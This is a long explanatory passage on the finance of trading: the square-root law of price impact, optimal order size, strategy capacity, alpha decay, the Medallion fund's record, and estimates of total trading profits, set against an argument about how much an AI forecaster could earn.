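Options give an informed trader more markets to trade in. Keller and Tseng (2026), in *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game*, extended Kyle's model to an unlimited number of assets, including options at every exercise price. A trader can then profit from knowing how volatile a share will be, even without knowing whether it will rise or fall. But each of these markets needs its own noise traders, or the orders there would reveal exactly what the informed trader knows.

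## How large trades move prices against the trader

In Kyle's model, every extra share the informed trader buys raises the price by the same amount. In records of real orders, however, doubling the size of an order raises its price impact by only about 40%. A small order therefore costs more than a linear rule fitted to large orders would suggest. The difference also changes how much a trader can earn from a good forecast.

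### The square-root law

A fund that wants to buy $50 million of a company's shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders and places them over minutes, hours or days. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder, meaning one trading decision executed as many small orders. From just before the first small order to just after the last, the price moves on average by:

I = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

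Here I is the price impact as a fraction of the price, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the amount traded, V is the total amount that all traders exchange in a day, and Y is a constant near 1.

Suppose investors trade $1 billion of a stock each day, its daily volatility is 2%, and Y is 1. Buying $10 million, or 1% of a day's volume, raises the price by 0.2%. Buying $40 million raises it by 0.4%, and buying $250 million raises it by 1%.

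These effects are large for purchases so small relative to the company. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, notes that a company's market value is typically about 200 times its daily trading volume, so the $10 million order buys only 0.005% of the company. Bouchaud, who works at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, recalls that traders in the 1980s thought buying 2% of a day's volume might move the price by 0.01%. The square-root law gives 0.28% for the same purchase of the share in the example.

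Because the purchase is split, the buyer does not pay the full impact on every share. The price increase also follows a square root during the order, so the average impact is two thirds of the final impact. The buyer of $250 million therefore pays an average of 0.67% above the starting price, or about $1.7 million extra.

### Evidence from Tokyo, options and Apple

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) is the most complete test, covering all trading accounts on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Earlier studies typically relied on records from particular hedge funds, which might not have been representative. Sato and Kanazawa used the exchange's server identifiers to follow each trader. They counted a trader's successive orders in the same direction for immediate execution as one metaorder. For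 each stock, they estimated the power of the metaorder's size, Q, that best fitted the price impact, where 1 would mean linear impact and 0.5 would mean a square root.

The exchange changed its trading system in 2015, so they estimated each stock's exponent separately before and after the change. This gave 2,299 estimates, each from more than 100,000 metaorders. The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks. To measure how much of that spread was noise, they simulated prices that followed an exact square root. The simulated estimates also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so measurement error explains nearly all the differences between stocks. The average Y across stocks was 0.84. The law also held for individual traders. Among 1,293 active traders, the average exponent was 0.493, and the spread, though much wider, was again close to the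 simulated one.

Options follow a similar rule. In *The square-root impact law also holds for option markets* (2016), Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud studied 450,000 of CFM's metaorders in options on more than 1,000 American stocks. An option's price implies a forecast of the share's volatility, and they measured how far CFM's trades moved that forecast. The exponents were 0.40 for long-dated options and 0.43 for short-dated ones, with Y between 0.5 and 0.6. *Market Impact* (2019), a separate study of options, found exponents of 0.56 and 0.53. A trader who moves from shares to options gains another market but faces the same kind of cost.

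*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple's shares, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The interval excludes linear impact, but the study is weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey because the public record of trades does not identify traders. Vasaikar instead inferred 1,012 metaorders from periods when either buying or selling dominated. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) argues that it is nearly impossible to identify real metaorders accurately from such records. Vasaikar's method probably merges orders from several traders, so the study gives a corrected Y of 0.34 alongside the fitted value of 0.69.

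Kyle and Obizhaeva (2020), in *The Market Impact Puzzle*, question whether the exponent is exactly one half, pointing to estimates closer to 0.6, including their own. They also warn that traders tend to abandon orders that become expensive and complete the cheap ones, so records of completed orders understate the cost of trading.

A more basic objection is that the price may rise during a purchase because the buyer correctly predicted that it would. CFM tested this in 2010 and 2011 by placing trades at random. According to Bouchaud, the random trades had a short-term impact indistinguishable from that of CFM's ordinary trades. This is good evidence that buying moves the price even when the buyer has made no prediction.

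### Rival explanations

Most theoretical models, including Kyle's, imply that price impact is linear in order size. One reason to expect this is that a curved relationship seems to allow arbitrage. Suppose an order moves the price by the square root of the number of shares, in cents. Ten purchases of 100 shares would raise the price by a dollar if each had its full effect, while selling all 1,000 shares at once would lower it by only 32 cents. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe this apparent arbitrage. It fails if later purchases have less effect than the first, as they do within a metaorder, or if the effect of each purchase fades before the sale.

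An early explanation of the square-root law relied on the risk that market makers take. A market maker who sells Q shares to the fund needs time proportional to Q/V to buy them back. Over that time, the price typically moves by σ√(Q/V), so charging in proportion to this risk produces the law. Bouchaud objects that such risks average out over many trades, so charging this much for them would be very profitable, and competitors would soon charge less.

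Other theories derive the curve from how metaorder sizes are distributed. If they are right, stocks with different mixes of large and small orders should have different exponents. Sato and Kanazawa tested two of these theories against the Tokyo data and found no relationship between a stock's mix of order sizes and its exponent.

Bouchaud favours an explanation based on latent liquidity, the orders that investors intend to place but have not yet shown to the market. Few investors are waiting to sell just above the current price, because most who were willing to sell there already have, but more are willing to sell at higher prices. If the number of shares investors would sell at each price is proportional to that price's distance from the current price, the total available up to a distance x is proportional to x². Buying Q shares therefore pushes the price up by an amount proportional to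 √Q.

However, this model produces the law only for orders that make up a large share of trading while they are being executed. For smaller orders, it predicts that trading ten times faster would roughly triple the impact, but the data show no such effect. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth acknowledge this problem in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026).

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) derives the law from the fact that price changes are nearly impossible to predict. If a fund's steady buying produced a steady rise, other traders would notice and trade against it until the pattern disappeared. The fund's effect on the price would then build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start doubles when the number of steps quadruples. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that a random walk is as likely to go down as up, while buying pushes the price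 up on average. They also consider it implausible that other traders could work out which anonymous orders belong together, as Bonart's derivation requires.

Their alternative is a calculation about volume. Suppose M equal metaorders make up a day's trading, and each moves the price by Yσ(1/M)^δ in a random direction. Their combined contribution to the day's variance is:

M × Y²σ² × (1/M)^(2δ) = Y²σ² × M^(1 − 2δ)

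If metaorders cause a fixed share of the variance regardless of how many there are, and Y is the same for all stocks, then δ must be one half. Bouchaud and colleagues admit they cannot yet explain why the share should be fixed.

The strongest sign that the cause is mechanical comes from Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025). In *The "double" square-root law*, they randomly reassigned the trader identities in the Tokyo data, creating artificial "metaorders" that no trader had decided to place. These orders followed the same law, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which the market reacts to a particular trader's plan. In a simulated market, *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) found that the law held only when large traders split their orders and new offers replaced those they used up.

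### Slower trading, and the price after the order ends

In the formula, impact does not depend on how long the trader takes to buy. Over four days instead of one, total market volume is four times as large, which halves the square root, but volatility is twice as large, which cancels the reduction. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues confirmed in the Tokyo data that impact depended on the size of the order and not on its duration. The law already describes orders that traders have split up, so spreading them over a longer period does not reduce the impact further.

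The data mostly cover orders completed within a day. A trader whose forecast stays valuable for months might do better by spreading purchases over a much longer period, because the effect of earlier purchases on the price fades.

Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, measured this fading in about 8 million metaorders that institutions placed in American stocks between 2007 and 2010. By the end of the day, the impact had fallen to two thirds of its peak on average. After about 50 days it was around one third, although by then other price movements made the estimate very uncertain. They corrected for institutions' tendency to keep buying the same stock on later days, which would hide the decline. Some of the remaining third may reflect the investors' correct forecasts. An earlier study of CFM's trades, *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Brokmann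 and colleagues, 2014), subtracted the return CFM had predicted and found that the rest was consistent with impact fading to zero.

Because the impact fades, a bad trade can look good at first. The buyer of $250 million pays 0.67% above the starting price on average, and the price finishes 1% above it, which gives a paper profit of about $830,000. That profit is gone once the impact has fallen to two thirds of its peak. When the impact has fallen to one third, the buyer has lost about $830,000, unless the price has also risen for the reason the buyer predicted.

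### The best trade size

Suppose a trader correctly expects a share to be worth a fraction α more than its current price. Here α stands for the edge, not for a fund's alpha. Assume for now that the trader can eventually sell at the higher value without any cost, for example because another company buys the shares for cash. The expected profit on a purchase of Q dollars is the edge minus the average impact, multiplied by the amount bought:

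profit = Q × (α − ⅔ × Yσ√(Q/V))

The trader should keep buying until an extra dollar adds as much to the total cost as it earns. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives:

α = Yσ√(Q/V)

So the trader stops when the price has risen all the way to the predicted value. Solving for Q gives the best order size, Q*, and substituting that into the profit formula gives the most the trader can expect to make:

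Q* = V × (α / Yσ)²

maximum profit = αQ* / 3 = Vα³ / (3Y²σ²)

The trader loses two thirds of the edge to price impact. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) derives the same relationship between edge and order size, apart from a constant, in a model where impact fades during trading.

For the share with $1 billion of daily volume and 2% volatility, with Y equal to 1, the results are:

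| Edge | Best order | Expected profit | Expected profit if the order cannot exceed $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $62.5 million | $0.10 million | $0.10 million |
| 1% | $250 million | $0.83 million | $0.58 million |
| 2% | $1 billion | $6.7 million | $1.6 million |
| 4% | $4 billion | $53 million | $3.6 million |

A trader with a 1% edge can expect to make at most about $830,000, whether they have $250 million or $250 billion. An order twice the best size would earn about $290,000, and one 2.25 times the best size would earn nothing. Buying too little reduces profit less, since an order half the best size would still earn about $660,000. Hey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry using estimates from CFM's futures trades. Traders who overestimated how quickly impact levels off bought too much and could lose money even when their forecast was accurate.

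The profit also rises with the cube of the edge. A trader with twice the edge can buy four times as much and keep twice as much on each dollar, for eight times the profit. A much better forecaster could therefore earn far more than a slightly better one from the same share. This supports the AI argument more than Kyle's model does, because better forecasts add less profit in that model.

If Y is 0.5, as Bouchaud reports for American stocks, the best order and the maximum profit are both four times as large as in the table.

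### Where the formula fails

Most traders also face a cost when they sell. If the trader must sell the shares through another metaorder, and the impact of the purchase has faded by then, the total cost doubles. The most profitable order and its expected profit both fall to a quarter of their previous size. With a 1% edge, that means buying $62.5 million of shares for an expected profit of about $210,000. The formula also ignores risk. A $250 million position in this share typically gains or loses $5 million a day, which is six times the expected profit from the whole trade even if selling costs nothing.

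The larger orders in the table go beyond most of the evidence. In the data used by Bucci and colleagues, the square root fits orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. CFM's futures orders also went no higher than 10%, and averaged around 0.1%. The fitted range in the options study does reach a full day's volume, but nobody has good measurements for orders larger than that. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues saw impact level off in metaorders made up of more than about 50 small orders. This could mean that very large purchases are cheaper than the formula implies, or just that traders attempt them when many shares are on offer.

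The last column of the table shows the trader's profit if the order is capped at 10% of daily volume to stay within the tested range. Once the order reaches that cap, profit no longer grows with the cube of the edge, and each additional percentage point of edge adds $1 million. The claim that a superhuman forecaster would earn enormous sums from a single company's stock therefore depends on how prices respond to orders that few people have ever placed.

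Other traders can also reduce the profit by acting on the same forecast. Bucci and colleagues treat all the metaorders in a stock on one day as a single order whose impact depends on the net amount. If two traders have the same 1% edge, buy at the same time and pay the same average price, they make about $720,000 together, instead of the $830,000 one would make alone. This is because, like rivals in Kyle's model, they buy more in total than would maximize their combined profit. Ten such traders make about $240,000 in total, or $24,000 each.

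The square-root rule may not hold for a trader whose predictions come true while they are still buying. Bonart derives it for trades that are unrelated to other price movements. When a trader has strong short-term information, Bonart's theory implies that impact grows in proportion to the order until it is about as large as the move the trader predicted. The most profitable order is roughly large enough to reach that point. If impact were linear up to there, doubling the edge would multiply the profit by four, instead of by eight as under the square-root rule.

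## Why successful strategies stop growing, and the Medallion fund

Price impact also limits a strategy's capacity, or how much capital it can profitably use. A fund that doubles its capital and keeps the same strategy must double the size of its orders, so it pays more for every dollar it trades.

*Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that capacity would be unlimited if trading costs rose only in proportion to the amount traded. Under the square-root law, the total cost of price impact rises with the amount traded to the power of 1.5. The expected daily profit on capital K is then:

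profit = mK − c(TK)^1.5

Here m is the daily return per dollar after all costs except price impact, T is the fraction of the portfolio that the fund trades each day, and c depends on the assets. Profit is greatest when:

K = (m / 1.5c)² ÷ T³

Two strategies can therefore earn the same return on small sums but have very different capacities. If one trades twice as much of its portfolio each day as the other, it has an eighth of the capacity.

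### Where a skilled manager's alpha goes

Capacity could explain why skilled fund managers so rarely earn alpha for their investors. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, made this argument with a model in which each manager can beat the index by some amount on the first dollar, but costs per dollar rise as the fund grows. Relative to the index, investors in the fund earn:

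excess return = skill − trading and research cost per dollar − fee

Investors add money to any fund with a positive expected excess return and withdraw it from any fund with a negative one. The money stops moving only when every fund's expected excess return is zero.

Suppose a manager can beat the index by 6.5% a year on the first dollar, and the average cost rises by one percentage point for every $100 million actively invested. With $325 million, the cost is 3.25%, so the manager beats the index by 3.25%, or $10.6 million a year. Each extra dollar actively invested would add more in costs than it earned over the index, so the manager puts any further money in the index. If the fee is 1.5%, investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $704 million, when the yearly fees equal the whole $10.6 million. A manager with twice the skill would earn four times as much over the index and run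 a fund of $2.8 billion, but investors would still only match the index after fees.

Investors cannot observe a manager's skill directly, so they estimate it from past returns. After a good year they raise their estimate and add money, which removes the extra return they could otherwise have expected the next year. This explains why investors put money into mutual funds that have done well, even though good performance rarely lasts.

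Berk and Green had to set average skill at 6.5% a year on the first dollar for their model to match the survival rates of real funds and the flows of money into them. At that level, about 80% of managers could beat a 1.5% fee, at least while their funds were tiny. But this estimate assumes that investors respond rationally to past returns. If they chase winners for bad reasons, the flows are poor evidence of skill. The model also predicts an alpha of zero after fees, whereas Fama and French found about −1%. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in fund size that come from investment returns.

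The assumption that growth reduces returns has better support. Hedge Fund Alpha's *When Fund Flows Take The Fun (Alpha) Away* describes research in which this effect was strongest at small, active funds with high expenses. Such funds probably hold shares that are hard to trade and spend more on finding each investment.

A machine that traded only its own money and reinvested its profits would reach the same limit once it had $325 million in the strategy above.

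### How much capital known strategies can absorb

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, estimated capacities for anomalies in American shares. They measured how much buying raises each share's price, then calculated how much new money could enter a strategy before the last trader to arrive made nothing. Their rough formula gives the capacity of each side of a strategy, meaning the shares it buys or the shares it sells short:

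capacity = market value of the side's shares × monthly return ÷ (price sensitivity × monthly turnover)

For a low-cost version of momentum, each side contained about 7% of a $20 trillion market. The return was 0.85% a month after bid-ask spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices), and the two sides' monthly turnover totaled 38%. Buying 1% of a company raised its price by about 6.5%, so the price sensitivity was 6.5. These figures give a capacity of $4.8 billion.

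More detailed estimates, which track each share separately, give these results for the end of 2012:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio on the first dollar | Fall in Sharpe ratio per $1 billion added | Capacity of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 0.20 | 0.001 | $169 billion |
| Profitable companies | 0.21 | 0.002 | $125 billion |
| Value | 0.20 | 0.004 | $51 billion |
| Momentum | 0.31 | 0.05 | $5.8 billion |
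| Drift after earnings news | 0.39 | 0.13 | $3.0 billion |
| Reversal (buying shares that have just lagged their industry) | 0.32 | 0.60 | $0.5 billion |

The strategies that trade most often seem to earn a higher return on the first dollar invested, but they have much less capacity. Even momentum, with a capacity of $4.8 billion, could not make anyone extremely rich. If price impact is linear, as the formula assumes, a single trader who used all of that capacity would lose half the return to price impact and make about $245 million a year.

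These estimates are uncertain. Using private trading records, Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz estimate momentum's capacity at $52 billion, about ten times the figure above. Novy-Marx and Velikov object that those records cover a fairly short period and only larger companies. If the higher figure is right, the single trader might make $2.7 billion a year.

### What happens when other traders learn of a strategy

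A strategy can also lose its profit because other traders discover it, which is one cause of what investors call alpha decay. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that researchers had reported as predicting share returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that should do best and selling short the fifth that should do worst. They compared returns during the period the original researchers had studied, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

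If a pattern came only from data mining, it should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, before most traders could read about it. If it came from investors' mistakes, and readers of the research traded against them, returns should fall further after publication. If it was a reward for risk, publication should make no difference, because investors would still want the same return for bearing it.

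The strategies' average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to data mining, since some traders may have seen drafts before publication, and at least the other 32 to trading by people who learned from the research. Consistent with this explanation, trading volume in the shares rose after publication, and short sellers bet more heavily against the ones that the research had identified as likely losers. Returns also stayed higher for strategies that relied on shares that were costly to trade.

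The remaining returns are measured before trading costs, which may take nearly all of them. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) subtracted bid-ask spreads from the post-publication returns of 120 anomalies. The average strategy lost 0.03% a month when it weighted all stocks equally. Versions that kept costs down made between 0.04% and 0.13% a month, or at most about 1.6% a year. These figures include only the costs a small trader would face, so a large trader would have earned even less.

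A trader can lose an edge because the market has changed, even without having grown too large. Short-term trend-following, which means buying assets that have recently risen and selling those that have recently fallen, stopped being profitable after 2008. If trend-followers had outgrown the strategy's capacity, it should still look profitable before trading costs. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) found that it does not, and that the order of events is the opposite of what a capacity limit would produce.

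### The Medallion fund's record

The Medallion fund, which Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies started in 1988, is the most famous exception to these disappointing results. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman made its yearly returns public in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at UCLA, then analysed them in a short paper.

LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* summarizes Cornell's figures, which show that the Medallion fund gained an average of 66.1% a year from 1988 to 2018, after trading costs but before fees, with a standard deviation of 31.7%. It never had a losing year before fees, and its smallest annual gain after the first two years was 31.5%. If Treasury bills paid about 3% a year, these returns imply a Sharpe ratio of about 2. Over 31 years, that gives a t-statistic of about 11, far above the 4.4 needed to reject luck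 as an explanation when testing 10,000 managers.

After fees, the average return was 39.2%. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) puts the fees at 5% of the fund's assets and 44% of the remaining profit, compared with a conventional 2% and 20%. In a year with a 66.1% gain, those fees would leave investors with 34.2%, so the higher reported average suggests that Renaissance charged less in earlier years. The firm closed the fund to new outside money in 1993 and later cashed out the remaining outsiders. Employees are now the only investors, and their fees go to their employer, so the return before fees is the better measure of how much the fund took from the market.

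Medallion made its money from a small edge on a very large number of trades. It held thousands of positions at a time, some for as long as a week or two (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades.

If wins and losses are equally large, a trader who is right 50.75% of the time gains an average of 1.5% of the amount at risk on each bet (50.75% minus 49.25%). After 10,000 independent bets, the trader still has a 7% chance of being behind. After a million, the chance is negligible.

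Such a small edge also requires an enormous amount of trading. Suppose a typical position gains or loses 2% of its value. The average profit is then 0.03%, or 3 cents on every $100 traded. To make 66% a year, the fund would have to open positions worth nearly nine times its own capital every trading day. If it held them for more than about an hour, it would need leverage. Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook the fund's "ample and cheap leverage", which it could get because its returns were consistent.

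Medallion has continued to do well. Fortune (2024) reported in its obituary of Simons that the fund had produced more than four times the return of the S&P 500. Business Insider's *Renaissance Technologies, Marshall Wace lead quant hedge fund peers* (2025) gives a 30% return for 2024. If that is after fees of 5% of assets and 44% of profits, the fund made about 59% before them.

### Attempts to explain the returns

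Cornell called Medallion the "ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency because he could find no risk that would justify its returns. The fund tended to move against the market, with an estimated sensitivity of about −1. Under the capital asset pricing model, this made it a kind of insurance, which should have earned less than Treasury bills. It had no significant exposure to small or cheap companies. It also didn't resemble a fund that sells insurance against crashes, since Cornell's figures show that it gained 56.6% in the dot-com crash and 74.6% in the financial crisis. Thirty-one yearly returns give only a rough estimate of a fund's risks, but no plausible error in that estimate would explain returns of 66% a year.

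Cornell also doubted that better trading could be the whole explanation. An investor who knew at the start of each month whether American shares would beat Treasury bills, and put all their money in whichever would do better, would have turned $100 into $331,288 over the 31 years. Medallion's returns before fees would have turned the same $100 into $398.7 million.

A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that it was wrong to compare Medallion with conventional investment. The consultant sees it as a technology business that needs some capital but not much, like the high-frequency trading firm Hudson River Trading. This is a good reply, because the investor with perfect monthly foresight makes only 372 decisions in 31 years, all about the same asset, while Medallion made millions of trades in many assets. A firm whose profit depends mainly on its computers and researchers can also earn a huge percentage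 return on its capital without earning an impossible number of dollars.

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, attributed Medallion's record to low trading costs, loyal staff who kept the methods secret, and discipline in limiting how much money the fund took on. The right to invest in Medallion gives employees a strong reason to stay. After Renaissance fired David Magerman for objecting to Mercer's politics, he sued, and the firm settled by giving him access to the fund, according to a book review for the CFA Institute. Renaissance thus kept knowledge that rivals could not buy, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument does not limit profits from such knowledge. Harvey still expects other firms to work out the algorithms eventually.

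Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, objects to Cornell's assumption that human reasoning must be able to explain investment results. He argues that machine-learning systems can discover things people do not know, but offers no evidence about how Medallion trades. If he is right about the fund, it is an early version of the forecaster in the AI argument, which makes its failure to keep compounding more relevant.

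These replies all explain how Renaissance could have found and kept an edge that others lacked. They therefore imply that the prices Medallion traded on were inefficient relative to Renaissance.

### Why the fortune did not compound

Reaching $398.7 million requires compound growth of 63.3% a year. This is lower than the 66.1% average because uneven returns compound more slowly than steady ones. For example, gains of 98% one year and 34% the next average 66%, but together they multiply an investor's money by 2.65, about the same as two gains of 63%. If Medallion had gained exactly 66.1% every year, $100 would have become about $680 million.

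No investor could have earned either sum, because the fund sometimes refused new money and would not let investors reinvest their gains. Whyte reports that it stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, although it made more than 29% after fees in each of those years. It paid out the profits instead of reinvesting them. A fund that stays at $10 billion and returns 66% a year before fees makes about $6.6 billion every year.

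The table compares this with what would happen if the fund could reinvest everything at 63.3%. The last column adds up the fund and all its past payouts, leaving out fees, taxes and anything the owners earn on the payouts.

| Years | $10 billion, profits reinvested | $10 billion, profits paid out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $116 billion | $43 billion |
| 10 | $1.35 trillion | $76 billion |
| 15 | $15.7 trillion | $109 billion |
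| 20 | $182 trillion | $142 billion |

The annual profit of $6.6 billion increases the owners' wealth by 66% in the first year but by less than 9% in the eleventh.

The fund's size is a little uncertain. Rekenthaler put it at only $3.5 billion in 2017, which seems too low. A 66% return would then earn the whole fund $2.3 billion a year, yet Simons alone reportedly made $1.6 billion in 2016 from his ownership of the firm.

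Renaissance set the $10 billion cap based on its judgement of its own strategies, so other traders may have different limits. A better forecaster might have a larger edge on each trade and find more kinds of trade. Jane Street's yearly revenue is already several times Medallion's profit. But Medallion had one of the best edges on record and still could not grow to a trillion dollars by reinvesting its profits.

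### Lower returns in larger funds

Renaissance's funds for outside investors are further evidence that Medallion cannot easily grow. They use different strategies and have much lower returns. In 2018, when Medallion made 76%, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund made 8.5% and Institutional Diversified Alpha made 3.2%.

Renaissance's Institutional Equities Fund managed nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025). If Renaissance could have earned Medallion's average return on that money and charged Medallion's fees, it would have collected about $11.5 billion a year. It probably didn't do this because it expected the returns to collapse at that size.

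The outside funds can also lose money quickly. The Institutional Equities Fund gained 22.7% in 2024 and another 11.85% in the first two months of 2025, then gave up those 2025 gains. Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, reported that the fund gained 12.65% in November but was still below its September level and up only 2.34% for the year. It must therefore have lost more than 11% in October, which left it down about 9% for the year.

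Results in 2026 have been better. The same fund gained 6% in October, a month in which many hedge funds lost money, and was up 12.3% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Diversified Alpha was up 22.4%. Even if these good returns continued, they would take years to multiply an investor's money.

D.E. Shaw, another firm that relies heavily on computer models, also regularly returns profits to clients. Bhandari and Mackenzie (2026) reported in *D.E. Shaw’s flagship funds trump market volatility to beat S&P 500* that its largest fund, Composite, made 18.5% after fees in 2025 and has averaged 12.9% a year since 2001. At 12.9% a year, $1 would grow to about $21 over 25 years if the profits were reinvested, but a client who receives the profits each year has to invest them somewhere else.

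Clients rarely choose to withdraw their profits. When the hedge fund firm Citadel offered to pay out the profits of its Wellington fund, investors took only about $300 million out of billions, according to Zawya (2025). Rekenthaler similarly argues that Medallion's investors will probably earn much less on their payouts, wherever they put them, than they did in the fund.

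## How much trading profit exists in the world

Capacity limits the profit from a single strategy, but a forecaster could run many strategies in many markets at once. Its total profit would depend on how much other traders lose or willingly pay for services such as immediate execution.

### One trader's gain is another's loss

This limit follows from the earlier point that active investors, as a group, earn the market return before costs. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991), the classic statement of the argument, defines an active investor as anyone who does not hold every security in proportion to its share of the market's value.

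Suppose shares worth $100 billion rise 10% in a year, and active investors own $60 billion of them. Together these investors gain $6 billion. If one of them starts with $6 billion and gains 20%, or $1.2 billion, the others gain only $4.8 billion on their $54 billion, or 8.9%. The $600 million that the winner made above the market return equals the amount by which the others fell short of it.

Sharpe added that the investors who beat the market after costs must manage a minority of the active money. This does not strictly follow, because many traders could each win a little from a few who lose a lot. But however skilled the winners are, their gains relative to the market must equal other active investors' losses, before costs.

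When the market rises 10%, people who own shares can gain without anyone else losing. A fund's total profit can therefore be much larger than its trading profit, which is the part above what its holdings would have earned anyway. Futures and options have no such shared gain, because before costs, one side of the contract makes exactly what the other side loses.

### What investors pay for active management

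French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, added up what investors in American shares spent on fund fees, investment managers and trading. He then subtracted what they would have spent if everyone had held the whole market passively. From 1980 to 2006 the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year. In dollars it grew from $7.0 billion to $101.8 billion.

American shares are now worth roughly $70 trillion, so the same percentage would be about $470 billion a year. The true percentage is probably lower today because index funds have grown and fees have fallen. If it has halved, the cost is about $235 billion a year.

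French deliberately left out transfers between investors. If a hedge fund buys underpriced shares from a pension fund, his total includes the fee the hedge fund charges its clients but not the pension fund's loss.

Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of what mutual funds take from the market comes closer to measuring those transfers. A later version of their paper raised the estimate from about $2 million to $3.2 million a year per fund. The sample included more than 6,000 funds between 1975 and 2011, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019). Even if all of them had existed at once, together they would have made only about $19 billion a year in 2000 dollars, or about $36 billion in today's money. CXO Advisory notes that the median fund lost $20,000 a month by this measure, so the gains came from fewer than half of the funds.

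The large gap between the two estimates matters for the AI argument because most of what mutual funds collect is fees from their own clients, which they receive whether or not they win anything from other traders. A machine that trades only its own money would have to attract clients before it could collect such fees.

### Hedge funds

LCH Investments, a firm that invested in hedge funds for its clients, published yearly estimates of their earnings. Its list for 2025, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025* reproduces, puts the gains of all hedge funds at $543 billion after fees, the highest ever. The top 20 managers made $115.8 billion of this, or 21%. TCI Fund Management made $18.9 billion, the most any manager has earned for investors in a year. Institutional Investor quotes LCH's chairman as saying that the top 20 made 41% of the 2025 gains, but 41% is their share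 of all gains since the funds began.

Much of the $543 billion came from rising markets. The total was $289 billion a year earlier, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn Close To $100 Billion In Profits*, and hedge fund managers are unlikely to have become almost twice as skilled since then. More recent returns give a rough idea of the market's share. Randall (2026), in *Top 100 global hedge funds lag broader sector in H1 2026*, reports that the largest funds that both buy shares and sell them short gained 9.2% in the first half of 2026. A benchmark with 60% exposure to the S&P 500 gained 6.2%, so about a third of those funds' gains came from something other than the market. Applying that share to the 2025 total gives about $180 billion.

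Managers' fees also came out of trading gains, so they belong in the pool. Hedge funds have charged $1.8 trillion in fees since 1969, about half of what they made from trading, according to The Star's *Hedge funds have charged almost US$2 trillion in fees since 1969* (2025). LCH's figures imply that the industry managed about $4.4 trillion in 2025. If funds charged the average fee French found for 1996 to 2007, 4.26% of assets a year, their fees for 2025 would be about $190 billion.

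The two parts total $370 billion. If the clients' extra return was only a reward for risks the benchmark leaves out, the pool is just the $190 billion in fees.

### Banks and trading firms

Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,500 employees, made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record and 11% more than JPMorgan Chase made (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul*, 2026). In 2023, Jane Street made $10.6 billion (The Star, *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul*, 2024). By mid-August 2026 it had made more than $40 billion for the year, even after losing roughly $15 billion in July (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, 2026).

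Some of this revenue is not trading profit in Sharpe's sense, because it comes from stakes in companies that became more valuable. In the third quarter of 2025, investments in private companies and funds added about $830 million, or 12% of revenue. Most of that came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). If such investments made up 12% of revenue all year, Jane Street made about $35 billion from everything else. Not all of that came from market making, because the firm also has what Hedgeweek calls a hedge-fund-like operation, which holds positions for longer.

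Its main rivals have grown quickly too. Citadel Securities made $12.2 billion from trading in 2025 (Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026)). In the second quarter of 2026 it had a record $7.3 billion in trading revenue, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and $3.3 billion of net income (Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*). Revenue fell to a little over $3.4 billion in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total above $15 billion (星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026)).

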